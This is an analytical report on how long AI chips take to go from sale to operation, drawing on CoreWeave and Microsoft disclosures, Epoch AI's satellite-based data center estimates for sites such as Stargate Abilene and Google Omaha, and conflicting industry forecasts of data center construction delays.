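CoreWeave reported the same problem in November 2025. A data center developer was behind schedule on a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no servers. According to CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), this delay directly caused construction in progress to rise by $2.8 billion in three months, to $6.9 billion.

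Unlike the large cloud companies, CoreWeave counts infrastructure as capex only once it is in service, so its capex roughly measures compute coming online. Capex for the quarter was $1.9 billion, while construction in progress, which covers assets not yet in service, rose by $2.8 billion. That rise was equal to 60% of the company's total spending of $4.7 billion.

The $6.9 billion balance was also larger than the quarter's spending. If assets enter service in the order they arrive, the oldest ones had already waited more than three months. Some of the balance may have been CoreWeave's own construction projects, which take longer to enter service than servers do, so the typical server may have waited less.

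The executives disagreed about the cause of such delays. Nadella emphasized power, while CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said there was plenty of power but a shortage of powered shells. Both could be right if a region has available electricity but few finished buildings that can use it.

CoreWeave was installing hardware "within weeks" at about the same time as it was storing equipment for a delayed site. Installation can take a few weeks if the hall is ready, but hardware for an unfinished hall waits for months. CoreWeave expected to clear most of the backlog of stored equipment in the first quarter of 2026.

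Microsoft was still short of running capacity a year after Nadella's remark. Delays in capacity from other companies helped keep its capex below forecast in the September 2026 quarter. *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Hood explained some of this capacity had slipped to the second half, which probably means January to June 2027 in Microsoft's fiscal calendar. She also said demand still exceeded supply.

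This later evidence is about late capacity, which does not always mean that chips are sitting in storage. Microsoft can order processors fairly late in a project, so it may delay the purchase if a hall is unfinished. The chips would start running later than planned, but their deployment lag would be normal because the vendor would also record the sale later.

### Sold and running compute at the end of 2025

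Epoch AI assumes a deployment lag with a median of about one quarter and a 90% range of 0.5 to 2 quarters, or about six weeks to six months. The lag covers server assembly and installation, and Epoch AI bases the installation part mainly on CoreWeave's disclosures. Epoch AI says detailed empirical evidence on these lags is lacking, so the range is an informed judgment.

The CoreWeave figures suggest that a lag of one quarter is reasonable for late 2025, when installation took weeks after the server maker finished its work. A quarter is probably too short for early 2025, because installation alone took CoreWeave about three months and the GB200 problems delayed other companies further.

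Epoch AI estimates the deployed stock on a given date as the total compute sold up to one lag earlier. With a one-quarter lag, the compute running at the end of December 2025 equals the compute sold by the end of September.

| Assumed deployment lag | Running at the end of 2025 | Sold but not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million H100e | None |
| One quarter | 16 million H100e | 4 million H100e |
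| Two quarters | 12 million H100e | 8 million H100e |

Four million H100e would equal about 1.6 million GB200 GPUs, worth about $59 billion at Epoch AI's middle price. The assumed lag also changes estimates of who uses the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had around 20% of the total if nearly all sold chips were running, and around 30% if chips took two quarters to deploy.

Epoch AI applies the same range of lags to individual companies.

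| Company | Owned at the end of 2025 | Estimated share running | Estimated running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million H100e | 69% (range 55% to 88%) | 3.42 million H100e |
| Meta | 2.31 million H100e | 74% (range 62% to 91%) | 1.72 million H100e |

Google's share is lower because more of its chips were new and still waiting. Its stock grew by a factor of about 3.7 during 2025, compared with 2.8 for Meta. The lower share does not mean that Google installs chips more slowly. Neither percentage comes from observing the companies' data centers, so neither is evidence that the assumed lag is correct.

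For Google, the lag is a larger source of uncertainty than the number of chips. The high estimate of how many chips it owns is 38% above the low one, while the high estimate of the share running is 60% above the low one. Better sales data would therefore remove less than half of the uncertainty about how many of its chips are running.

The lag affects compute estimates even when a company discloses its power capacity. To convert OpenAI's 1.9 GW into H100e, Epoch AI has to estimate which chips were using that power. If chips take longer to deploy, fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Blackwells, which provide more compute per watt than Hoppers. Because the lag is uncertain, estimated compute per megawatt ranges from 17% below the central value to 16% above it.

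Counting every vendor's chips the same way can introduce smaller errors. If Amazon's 1.4 million "landed" chips were already working, subtracting a deployment lag would remove some running chips from the total. All 1.4 million amount to only about 0.9 million H100e, so the effect on the world total is small. Retired chips are probably a minor problem too, because most of the compute ever sold is only a year or two old. Applying a single lag to every chip is a bigger simplification, because waits vary so much between ready and unfinished halls.

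### Would a bottleneck show up in chip sales?

Epoch AI argues indirectly that long delays have not been widespread. If cloud companies lacked places to install chips for a long time, they would eventually buy fewer. Epoch AI therefore infers from healthy sales growth at vendors such as Nvidia that the industry probably had no severe bottleneck recently. It accepts that companies may buy chips early to secure supply, but expects this to become irrational or too expensive eventually.

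Storing chips is expensive. In August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 rented for about $3.30 an hour. At that rate, an owner who stores a chip for three months loses about $7,200 in rent, almost a fifth of the purchase price, and the chip also loses value as newer ones arrive.

A buyer can sometimes avoid part of that cost. CoreWeave's affected customer agreed to start later and keep the full length of its contract, so CoreWeave postponed the revenue without losing it. The company kept adding equipment while it waited, and it expected 2026 capex to be well over double the 2025 figure. Its capex fell short of plan mainly because it does not count stored equipment as capex, so the shortfall did not indicate a cut in chip purchases.

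The GB200 problems are the closest thing to a direct test of Epoch AI's argument, and they did not show up in chip sales. Blackwell revenue rose from $11 billion in one quarter to roughly $25 billion in the next while heating problems were delaying deployments. The argument allows for temporary problems, but the deployment lag is only a few months long, so a disruption of a few months can double it before it affects sales.

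Chip sales can also grow at a healthy rate if the lag is long but stable, because a constant lag does not change the growth rate. A lengthening lag would be more likely to hurt sales, because buyers would have to store a growing share of the chips they bought.

High rental prices mean that running compute is scarce, but the cause could be too few chips or too few finished halls. In August 2026, Intrator said that prices for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, were reaching new highs, and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026). Such prices also give cloud companies a reason to keep ordering chips for halls that are not ready, since the chips should earn a high rent once they are running.

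Microsoft's September 2026 quarter supports Epoch AI's argument better, because late capacity and lower spending coincided. But Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which it records only when they begin. Some or all of the shortfall may have come from leases on late buildings, rather than from Microsoft buying fewer chips.

Strong chip sales over several years are good evidence that the lag has not kept growing throughout, but only weak evidence of whether it is one quarter or two. The difference between one quarter and two changes the estimate of running compute at the end of 2025 by 4 million H100e.

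## Measuring a site's power and opening date from outside

An AI data center gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Outsiders can therefore date a site's construction and estimate its power without company accounts or chip sales. The most detailed public record is Epoch AI's database, which covered 99 AI data centers at the end of November 2026. It dates roofs and cooling equipment from direct observation, but its dates for when chips start running often depend on assumptions about the lag itself.

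### Finding a site and dating the building work

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases. When a report names only a county, researchers search satellite images for the building. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings as Amazon's because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana.

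A modern AI data center has three visible features that a warehouse or factory of the same size usually lacks: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

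Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite arrive about every three days, weather permitting, and are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and these images are much scarcer. Epoch AI has five high-resolution images of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and five of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska.

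When an event falls between two images, researchers need other documents to narrow down the date. The second building at Abilene looked unfinished on 26 September 2025 and finished on 15 January 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the building's opening to 24 December 2025, the expected completion date in a state filing.

Permits also help estimate a site's power. A data center normally needs an air permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Sixty generators of 3 MW, for example, could supply 180 MW. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less, so an estimate based only on the permit can be too low. Permits also describe plans, which may change.

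### From cooling units to power

To convert cooling equipment into power, Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
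- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Peak PUE, the ratio at full capacity, is usually a little higher than the average PUE that companies publish, because cooling needs more electricity on hot days. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

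One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute make one cooling tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW.

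The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only how much heat the towers can remove. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling could serve at least 175 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run its towers well below their limit. Cooling capacity is therefore better evidence of how much computing equipment a building could support than of how much it contains.

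The method also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for their size. The resulting estimate of 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### From power to chips in one building

Abilene is a better site for carrying the calculation through to chips because the companies involved have disclosed more. Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure. The lowest estimate is 5% below that and the highest is 29% above.

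Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.43. The number of chips is then

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as its memory and ordinary processors. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For the GB200 racks at Abilene, the two overheads multiply to about 1.74. Each GPU in these racks can draw 1,200 watts, so Building 1 has room for

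103,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 49,300 chips.

At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that comes to roughly 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates 127,000 H100e, based on about 50,000 chips. If the facility power were 139 MW instead of 147 MW, the same method would give about 120,000 H100e, and at 190 MW it would give about 164,000.

An analyst who already knows the number of chips can run the calculation in reverse:

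IT power = chip quantity × server power per chip × IT overhead.

With 50,000 chips and about 1.83 kilowatts of server power per chip, this method gives 104 MW. Epoch AI trusts it more than counting cooling units, but companies rarely disclose how many chips a site has.

In September 2026, Oracle said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is exactly 103 MW per building, which is good evidence that the power estimate is right, though Oracle and Crusoe work on the same project and may both be quoting the design figure.

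### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value at sites where another estimate was available. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data. Its finding that 80% of IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value is a fairer guide. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means 71 to 140 MW.

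An error of this size matters when measuring a lag of a few months. At recent growth rates, a one-quarter deployment lag makes sold compute only about 26% larger than running compute, and a single site's power estimate can easily be wrong by more than that. Independent errors would largely cancel across 99 sites, but a flaw in the cooling model or the assumed PUE would push many estimates in the same direction.

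The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database misses many data centers under 100 MW, which attract less news coverage and are harder to find.

Most of the difference between the compute sold and the compute seen at these sites is probably hardware running in places that Epoch AI has not found or studied, so an analyst can't treat it all as idle chips. The coverage figure also depends on Epoch AI's chip sales estimates, so it is not an independent check on them.

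Growth in Epoch AI's database is a poor guide to construction because much of it came from adding sites, some of which were already running. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 sites and about 15% of world compute. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and 44% of world compute.

Revised estimates for known sites also make the total jump. Between 27 and 30 November 2026, the combined IT power rose from 15.1 GW to 15.7 GW. Most of the rise came from higher estimates for two sites, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 (up 300 MW) and Meta's Prometheus (up at least 200 MW). These increases probably reflect revisions rather than chips switched on during those three days.

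### From cleared land to the first running building

Epoch AI counts construction time from the first visible land clearing or building work, or from a permit that shows work starting. It dates first operation from the first sign that the site is using power or is otherwise running. A site reaches the third milestone when its facility power passes 1 GW, even if some buildings are unfinished.

| Site | Construction start | First building running | Time to first operation | Time to 1 GW |
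|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 | 16 months | 29 months (estimated) |
| Google Omaha | 25 November 2021 | 8 April 2024 | 28 months | Not reached |

Abilene fits Epoch AI's observation that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Omaha took almost twice as long to open its first building, although each of its buildings has less power. Two sites are too few to show why, but the comparison shows that a site's size is a poor guide to how long its first building takes.

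Construction time also depends on the start date chosen. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* measures 12 months at Abilene, from September 2024, when Crusoe began putting up the first two buildings, to September 2025. Counting from the start of land preparation adds four months. Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to advanced AI work in early 2025, according to GlobeSt, so its construction time could be counted from either date.

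In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that sites would take 1 to 3.6 years to reach the full 1 GW. These figures were forecasts, because Epoch expected the first site to pass 1 GW in January 2026. By the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 had reached 1,246 MW of IT power alone, and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had reached 1,037 MW. Abilene has 824 MW of IT power but about 1.18 GW of facility power.

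Abilene needs seven buildings to pass 1 GW of facility power, and Oracle had delivered six by 10 September 2026, so the time to 1 GW is more than 27 months. Epoch AI estimated the 1 November date for the last two buildings by comparing Building 8 with Building 3. In March 2026, Building 8 looked about as complete as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 opened seven months after that stage, in April 2026, and assumed the same interval for Building 8.

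It has since moved Building 3's opening to 23 May. With that date, the same reasoning would put Building 8 in mid-November, about two and a half weeks later. The change is small for a project of more than two years, but neither date has been checked against a high-resolution image, because the latest one of the site dates from July.

These times leave out the earliest part of the conversion lag, between a spending announcement and the start of work on the land. They also leave out failed plans, because Epoch AI includes a planned data center only if construction has started and it has a significant chance of completion. An investor who hears of a new project should therefore expect a longer average wait than the database shows, and some chance that it never opens.

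### Two assumptions that the site data cannot test

Satellite images can show when a roof is finished but not when technicians have installed the racks. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time for interior work, rack installation and network connections. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as operating until it sees evidence of both.

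An analyst who measures the time from roof to operation in this database will therefore often get 150 days, which only repeats the assumption and is not evidence of how fast companies fit out their halls. Estimates by analogy have the same problem. Epoch AI expects Omaha's fourth building to take 20 months from foundation to operation because the third did, so the fourth adds no information about construction speed until it opens.

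At Abilene, the default can be tested against a date from another source. Building 4 had a complete roof by 26 September 2025, so the default implies it would be running by late February 2026. Only 80% of its chillers were in place in mid-January, but by 24 March the building looked complete from outside. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at the site, enough for only the first two buildings. Building 4 was therefore still not fully running at least 208 days after its roof was finished.

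Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch corrected the opening date of Buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May because of Oracle's post. For three weeks, the database had prematurely counted 206 MW of IT power, or about 254,000 H100e, as running. *Where Are All the Data Centers?*, an article in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter skeptical of the AI boom, cites unnamed sources who described a third Abilene building as finished but containing barely any equipment. Their account fits Oracle's figure.

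One building is too little evidence to set a better default than 150 days. It suggests the likely direction of error at sites where racks arrive late, since a building can look finished from above for weeks or months before its chips run. Heat is more direct evidence that the chips are running. SynMax, which sells data center monitoring, uses thermal images from drones to confirm operation, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images too.

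The second assumption is about which chips a building contains. When Epoch AI does not know, it infers them from the owner's purchases, assuming that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Google data center opening in early 2026 has a mix of v6e and v7 TPUs. Epoch AI estimates the same power for every building in Omaha, so the differences in their estimated compute show how much the assumed chips affect the estimates.

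| Omaha building | Opening date | IT power | Compute added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e | 500 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e | 600 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e | 5,100 |

Building 3's estimated compute is 2.3 times Building 2's because it opened 19 months later and should contain newer chips. At that average rate of improvement, assuming a lag of two quarters instead of one would lower Building 3's estimate by about 12%. An opening date that is a quarter too early would cause an error of similar size.

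If the site estimates and the chip sales estimates give similar totals for running compute, that is weak evidence that the lag is one quarter, because both assume the same lag. Abilene's compute estimate is more informative because the companies disclosed the type of chip, but it still gives only a loose measure of installation time. Oracle began delivering GB200 racks to the site in June 2025, and Crusoe announced on 30 September that the first phase was live, so the earliest racks may have waited about three months and later ones less. Epoch AI judged that three months was enough time to fill Building 1, but did not measure how long it took.

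### Contracted, connected, energized and active power

The power figures that companies announce often describe a stage before chips are running. Contracted power is what a company has secured by agreement, sometimes for an unbuilt site. Connected power has a physical link to the grid or to an on-site power plant. Energized power is live and available to the data halls, and active power serves installed computing equipment that is ready for work. Usage varies, and Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computing clusters come online.

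The first phase at Abilene shows why the last two stages differ. Cleanview, which tracks data center power projects, reports that the site energized 200 MW in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that only Building 1, with 103 MW of IT power, was fully running then. The second building took another three months.

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that a data center shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, while the average wait for a power connection is four years, citing the property company JLL for the second figure. A developer who requested power on the day construction began could have an empty shell for two years or more.

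Crusoe avoided such a wait at Abilene. A 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, could supply the first two buildings. Crusoe also installed gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW. Cleanview found that these took 13 months to build. The larger 1 GW substation was still unfinished in January 2026. An analyst who saw only that substation would have wrongly concluded that the campus could not be running yet.

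CoreWeave regularly reports both contracted and active power, which differ widely. The industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that the company had over 4.6 GW under contract and over 1.7 GW active at the end of September 2026. During that quarter, CoreWeave added more than 900 MW of contracted power but only about 200 MW of active power. Earlier figures come from CoreWeave's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its call for the following quarter, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*.

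| End of quarter | Contracted power | Active power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2.2 GW | 0.47 GW | 21% |
| September 2025 | 2.9 GW | 0.59 GW | 20% |
| June 2026 | 3.7 GW | 1.5 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | 4.6 GW | 1.7 GW | 37% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the time from contract to active power. CoreWeave added about 600 MW of contracts in the second quarter of 2025, so it had about 1.6 GW under contract at the end of March and probably reached 1.7 GW in April. Its active power reached 1.7 GW about 17 months later, in September 2026. If CoreWeave activates power in the order it signs contracts, the newest capacity active that month took about 17 months to go from contract to active power.

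CoreWeave does not always open sites in the order it signed for them, because it can rent a nearly finished hall and open it before an earlier site. If it has done so, some contracts took much less than 17 months and others are taking longer. The estimate is still useful because it uses neither the 150-day assumption nor the one-quarter lag. It measures a longer interval than either, since much of the contracted power was for halls that still had to be built.

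The wait may be getting longer. CoreWeave still forecasts more than 1.85 GW of active power at the end of 2026. If it ends the year at that level, the same calculation gives a wait of about 20 months. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* sets a goal of more than 8 GW by 2030, which would require adding capacity much faster than the 200 MW the company added in its latest quarter.

Active power is a capacity, not a measure of electricity used. Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A site that draws 70 MW may therefore have 100 MW of equipment installed, and the 30 MW difference would not mean that chips were in storage.

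### What satellites miss

Some equipment is hard to see from outside. Amazon's standard AWS data center can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious outdoor cooling fans, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, so this gap in coverage may shrink. Water-cooled chillers are also often indoors, and some data centers in hot countries have indoor substations.

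Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power draw. A report from the Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show the chips, but argues that they can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The report is not a fully independent defense of the method, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

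Epoch AI's own corrections partly support Heim and Pilz. In April 2026, an industry expert said that five buildings and a tent at Meta's Prometheus site did not contain the AI chips that Epoch AI had assigned to them. Excluding these structures lowered the projected compute of the finished site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. The structures were visible, but their appearance had not shown what they were for.

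Images also cannot show who uses the chips, and a site's rental terms are often secret. OpenAI's use of Abilene is public, but Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as only a speculative user of Omaha. When several customers share a site, the date each one gained compute can remain unknown even if the building's opening date is known precisely.

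## How often announced sites open on time

Epoch AI adds a planned data center to its database only after construction has started, so the database can't show what share of announced sites miss their dates. Three research firms published findings on missed dates for 2026, and their figures seem to conflict.

In February, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) predicted that 30% to 50% of the large data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 would be late. Wang is an analyst at Sightline Climate, which researches energy projects. In April, SynMax estimated from satellite images that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 would miss their dates by more than three months, according to *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (Tom's Hardware).

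Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis disputed the claim that half of 2026 capacity was in trouble. Over six months, the firm's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites.

All three firms sell this kind of data. Sightline Climate (2026) reserves its underlying datasets for clients, SynMax sells access to its project-by-project list of delays, and SemiAnalysis sells its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 5,000 facilities. Warnings of hidden delays help sell this data, as do claims that rival trackers are careless. Outsiders cannot recompute any of the three results without the full lists of sites.

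### The basis of the 30% to 50% forecast

Sightline Climate tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 MW, all announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling 16 GW, were due in 2026. In February, about 5 GW was under construction and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Wang based the forecast on 2025, when 26% of the expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects moved their opening dates.

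Latitude Media reports the 2025 figure as 26% of 110 projects, not 26% of capacity. Both can be true if the late projects were of average size. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) also lists the 10% separately from the 26%. Together they make 36%, or about 40 projects that missed their original dates, which is within the range Wang predicted for 2026.

The forecast fits poorly with the construction count. Sightline Climate puts typical building time at 12 to 18 months, so a site not under construction in February could not normally open by December. That would make 11 of the 16 GW late, or 69%. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that the 11 GW could open on time only if construction sped up dramatically.

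More likely, the count of 5 GW missed a lot of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found more than 5 GW under construction at the sites of the two largest cloud companies alone. Arnold, in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted over 23 GW under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, although that total includes sites due after 2026.

Even under the pessimistic forecast, in which 30% to 50% of the 16 GW is late, 8 to 11 GW would open in 2026. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, according to Axios, so the capacity opened each year would still grow by at least a third.

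Some later coverage overstated the forecast. TechSpot said it covered US data centers that would be "delayed or canceled", but it was worldwide, and Sightline Climate knew of only nine canceled projects. That number may be too low, since Wang says in *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) quotes figures from a July report by another firm, Currence. Those figures match the ones Sightline Climate published in February, including the 777 projects, so the Currence report does not independently confirm them.

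### Which projects belong in the count

A completion rate depends heavily on its denominator, the group of projects that an analyst expects to open. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline Climate's group contains too many speculative projects from inexperienced developers. One is Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW due in 2026, where satellite images showed no physical progress.

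Another example is Cloudburst's site in San Marcos, Texas, where the developer announced a 1.2 GW campus but promised only the first 50 MW for 2026. Some public estimates count the full 1.2 GW as due that year. If the site is late, those estimates overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

Sightline Climate's group also leaves out projects announced before 2024, which have had the longest time to finish. Wang told Latitude Media that developers probably planned the 2025 projects two to three years ahead. With the same lead time, many sites opening in 2026 would date from 2023 or earlier. Including speculative projects and excluding older ones both raise the share that looks late.

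SemiAnalysis moves most early projects to 2028 or later in its forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source, and approved permits. They also look for orders of equipment with long delivery times, because such orders require a deposit.

A filter like this is useful for forecasting total compute, but someone judging a new press release needs the completion rate of all announced projects. An analyst has to apply the filter before knowing the results, because removing projects once they start to look late would make almost any group seem to be on time.

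Experienced developers also miss dates. QTS, a large developer that publishes the status of its projects, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of that capacity was still under construction, although QTS had committed to opening it by the end of 2025. Wang nevertheless found that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies, which is also SemiAnalysis's view.

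The measured shortfall also depends on whether projects or gigawatts are counted. In January 2026, SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* projected that the year's new capacity would fall at least 4 GW, or about 18%, short of a 22.6 GW target. SynMax later gave a figure of 40% for projects. The project figure may be higher partly because small projects are late more often than large ones. It also includes delays within the year, since a site due in March that opens in August is late but still adds to the 2026 total.

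SynMax's tracker covers the United States, and its projection allowed for up to 18.6 GW of new capacity there. Sightline Climate's list had only 16 GW planned for the entire world. The two firms must have counted different groups of projects, although news reports presented their results as agreeing.

SynMax's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) estimated that over 8 GW of the 35 GW due in 2025 and 2026 would be late, mainly because the sites showed no construction activity. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time.

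| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SynMax, 2025 | 35 GW due in 2025 and 2026 | Over 8 GW late (more than a fifth) |
| SynMax, January 2026 | 22.6 GW due in 2026 | At least 18% missing at year-end |
| Wang, February 2026 | 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 | 30% to 50% late |
| Tom's Hardware on SynMax, April 2026 | US projects due in 2026 | About 40% more than three months late |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | US capacity due in one to two years | 40% to 50% not on time |
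| Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 | SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 | Revised by about 1% (own sites) and under 5% (leased) |

### Late compared with which date

The last row of the table measures revisions to SemiAnalysis's forecasts, while the other rows measure delays against developers' promised dates. Suppose a developer promises a site for June 2026 and SemiAnalysis expects it in January 2027 from the start. If it opens in January 2027, it is seven months later than promised, but SemiAnalysis has not had to revise its forecast.

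Small revisions to a total can also hide large changes at single sites, because early openings offset late ones. The 1% and 5% figures cover only capacity at the end of 2026, so they did not change when SemiAnalysis moved Oracle's New Mexico campus from 2027 to 2029. The figures are good evidence that the firm had already allowed for most delays, but they do not show that developers met their announced dates.

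SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) measures delay against the date a company gave investors or, if there was none, the date recorded by SynMax's partner IIR Energy. IIR Energy's dates are not always reliable. It listed two Microsoft buildings in Virginia as starting up on 28 November 2025, and SynMax had marked them as completed. On 16 December, SynMax used a drone to check the site and found crews still building them.

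Companies may also have internal schedules that differ from their public ones. Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, is planned to have ten buildings and 1.4 GW, with delivery due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, with signs of building work on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Tom's Hardware reports that Oracle and OpenAI told the Financial Times the work was on schedule. SynMax and the companies could both be right if "on schedule" referred to a later date for most of the buildings.

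A related problem is that revised opening dates can hide delays. In late 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages* described a Bloomberg report that Oracle had moved some sites from 2027 to 2028. An analyst who uses the latest promised date would count such a site as on time if it opened in 2028. Measuring the delay requires the original date.

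### Three delayed sites

Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed three delays from company statements, local filings and satellite images. They chose these cases partly to show that SemiAnalysis had spotted the problems early, so the cases illustrate how delays happen but not how common they are.

| Site | Target | Later target | Outcome or latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 25 MW | July 2025 | | About October 2025 |
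| Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 MW | September 2025 | | January or February 2026 |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 100 MW | End of 2025 | | About 25 MW running in mid-December 2025 |
| Core Scientific, sites for CoreWeave including Denton | First deliveries by mid-2025 | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Several Denton buildings without chillers in late October 2025 |
| Oracle, New Mexico | Fourth quarter of 2026 | First half of 2027 | SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029 |

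The developer of the Nebius site, DataOne, had no record of building data centers in the United States. It planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months by using prefabricated parts. Late deliveries added two months, and fitting the electrical and cooling equipment then took longer than planned. The work took 10 to 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast. The delay was four or five months measured from the published September target, and six or seven months measured from the four-month plan.

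Core Scientific's schedule slipped several times. In late 2024, it expected to start delivering sites to CoreWeave by the middle of 2025. After permitting problems and the GB200 redesign, it promised 250 MW by the end of 2025, then reported further delays. The missing chillers in October made even the year-end target implausible, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients before CoreWeave's November earnings call. On that call, CoreWeave blamed a late powered shell, which was probably one of these buildings.

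Oracle's New Mexico campus had funding and a large customer but lacked an approved source of power. The developer, STACK Infrastructure, planned two gas-fired power plants on the site and sought to permit each as a minor source of pollution, which means emitting less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, the state postponed its decision by three months and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells, which emit much less.

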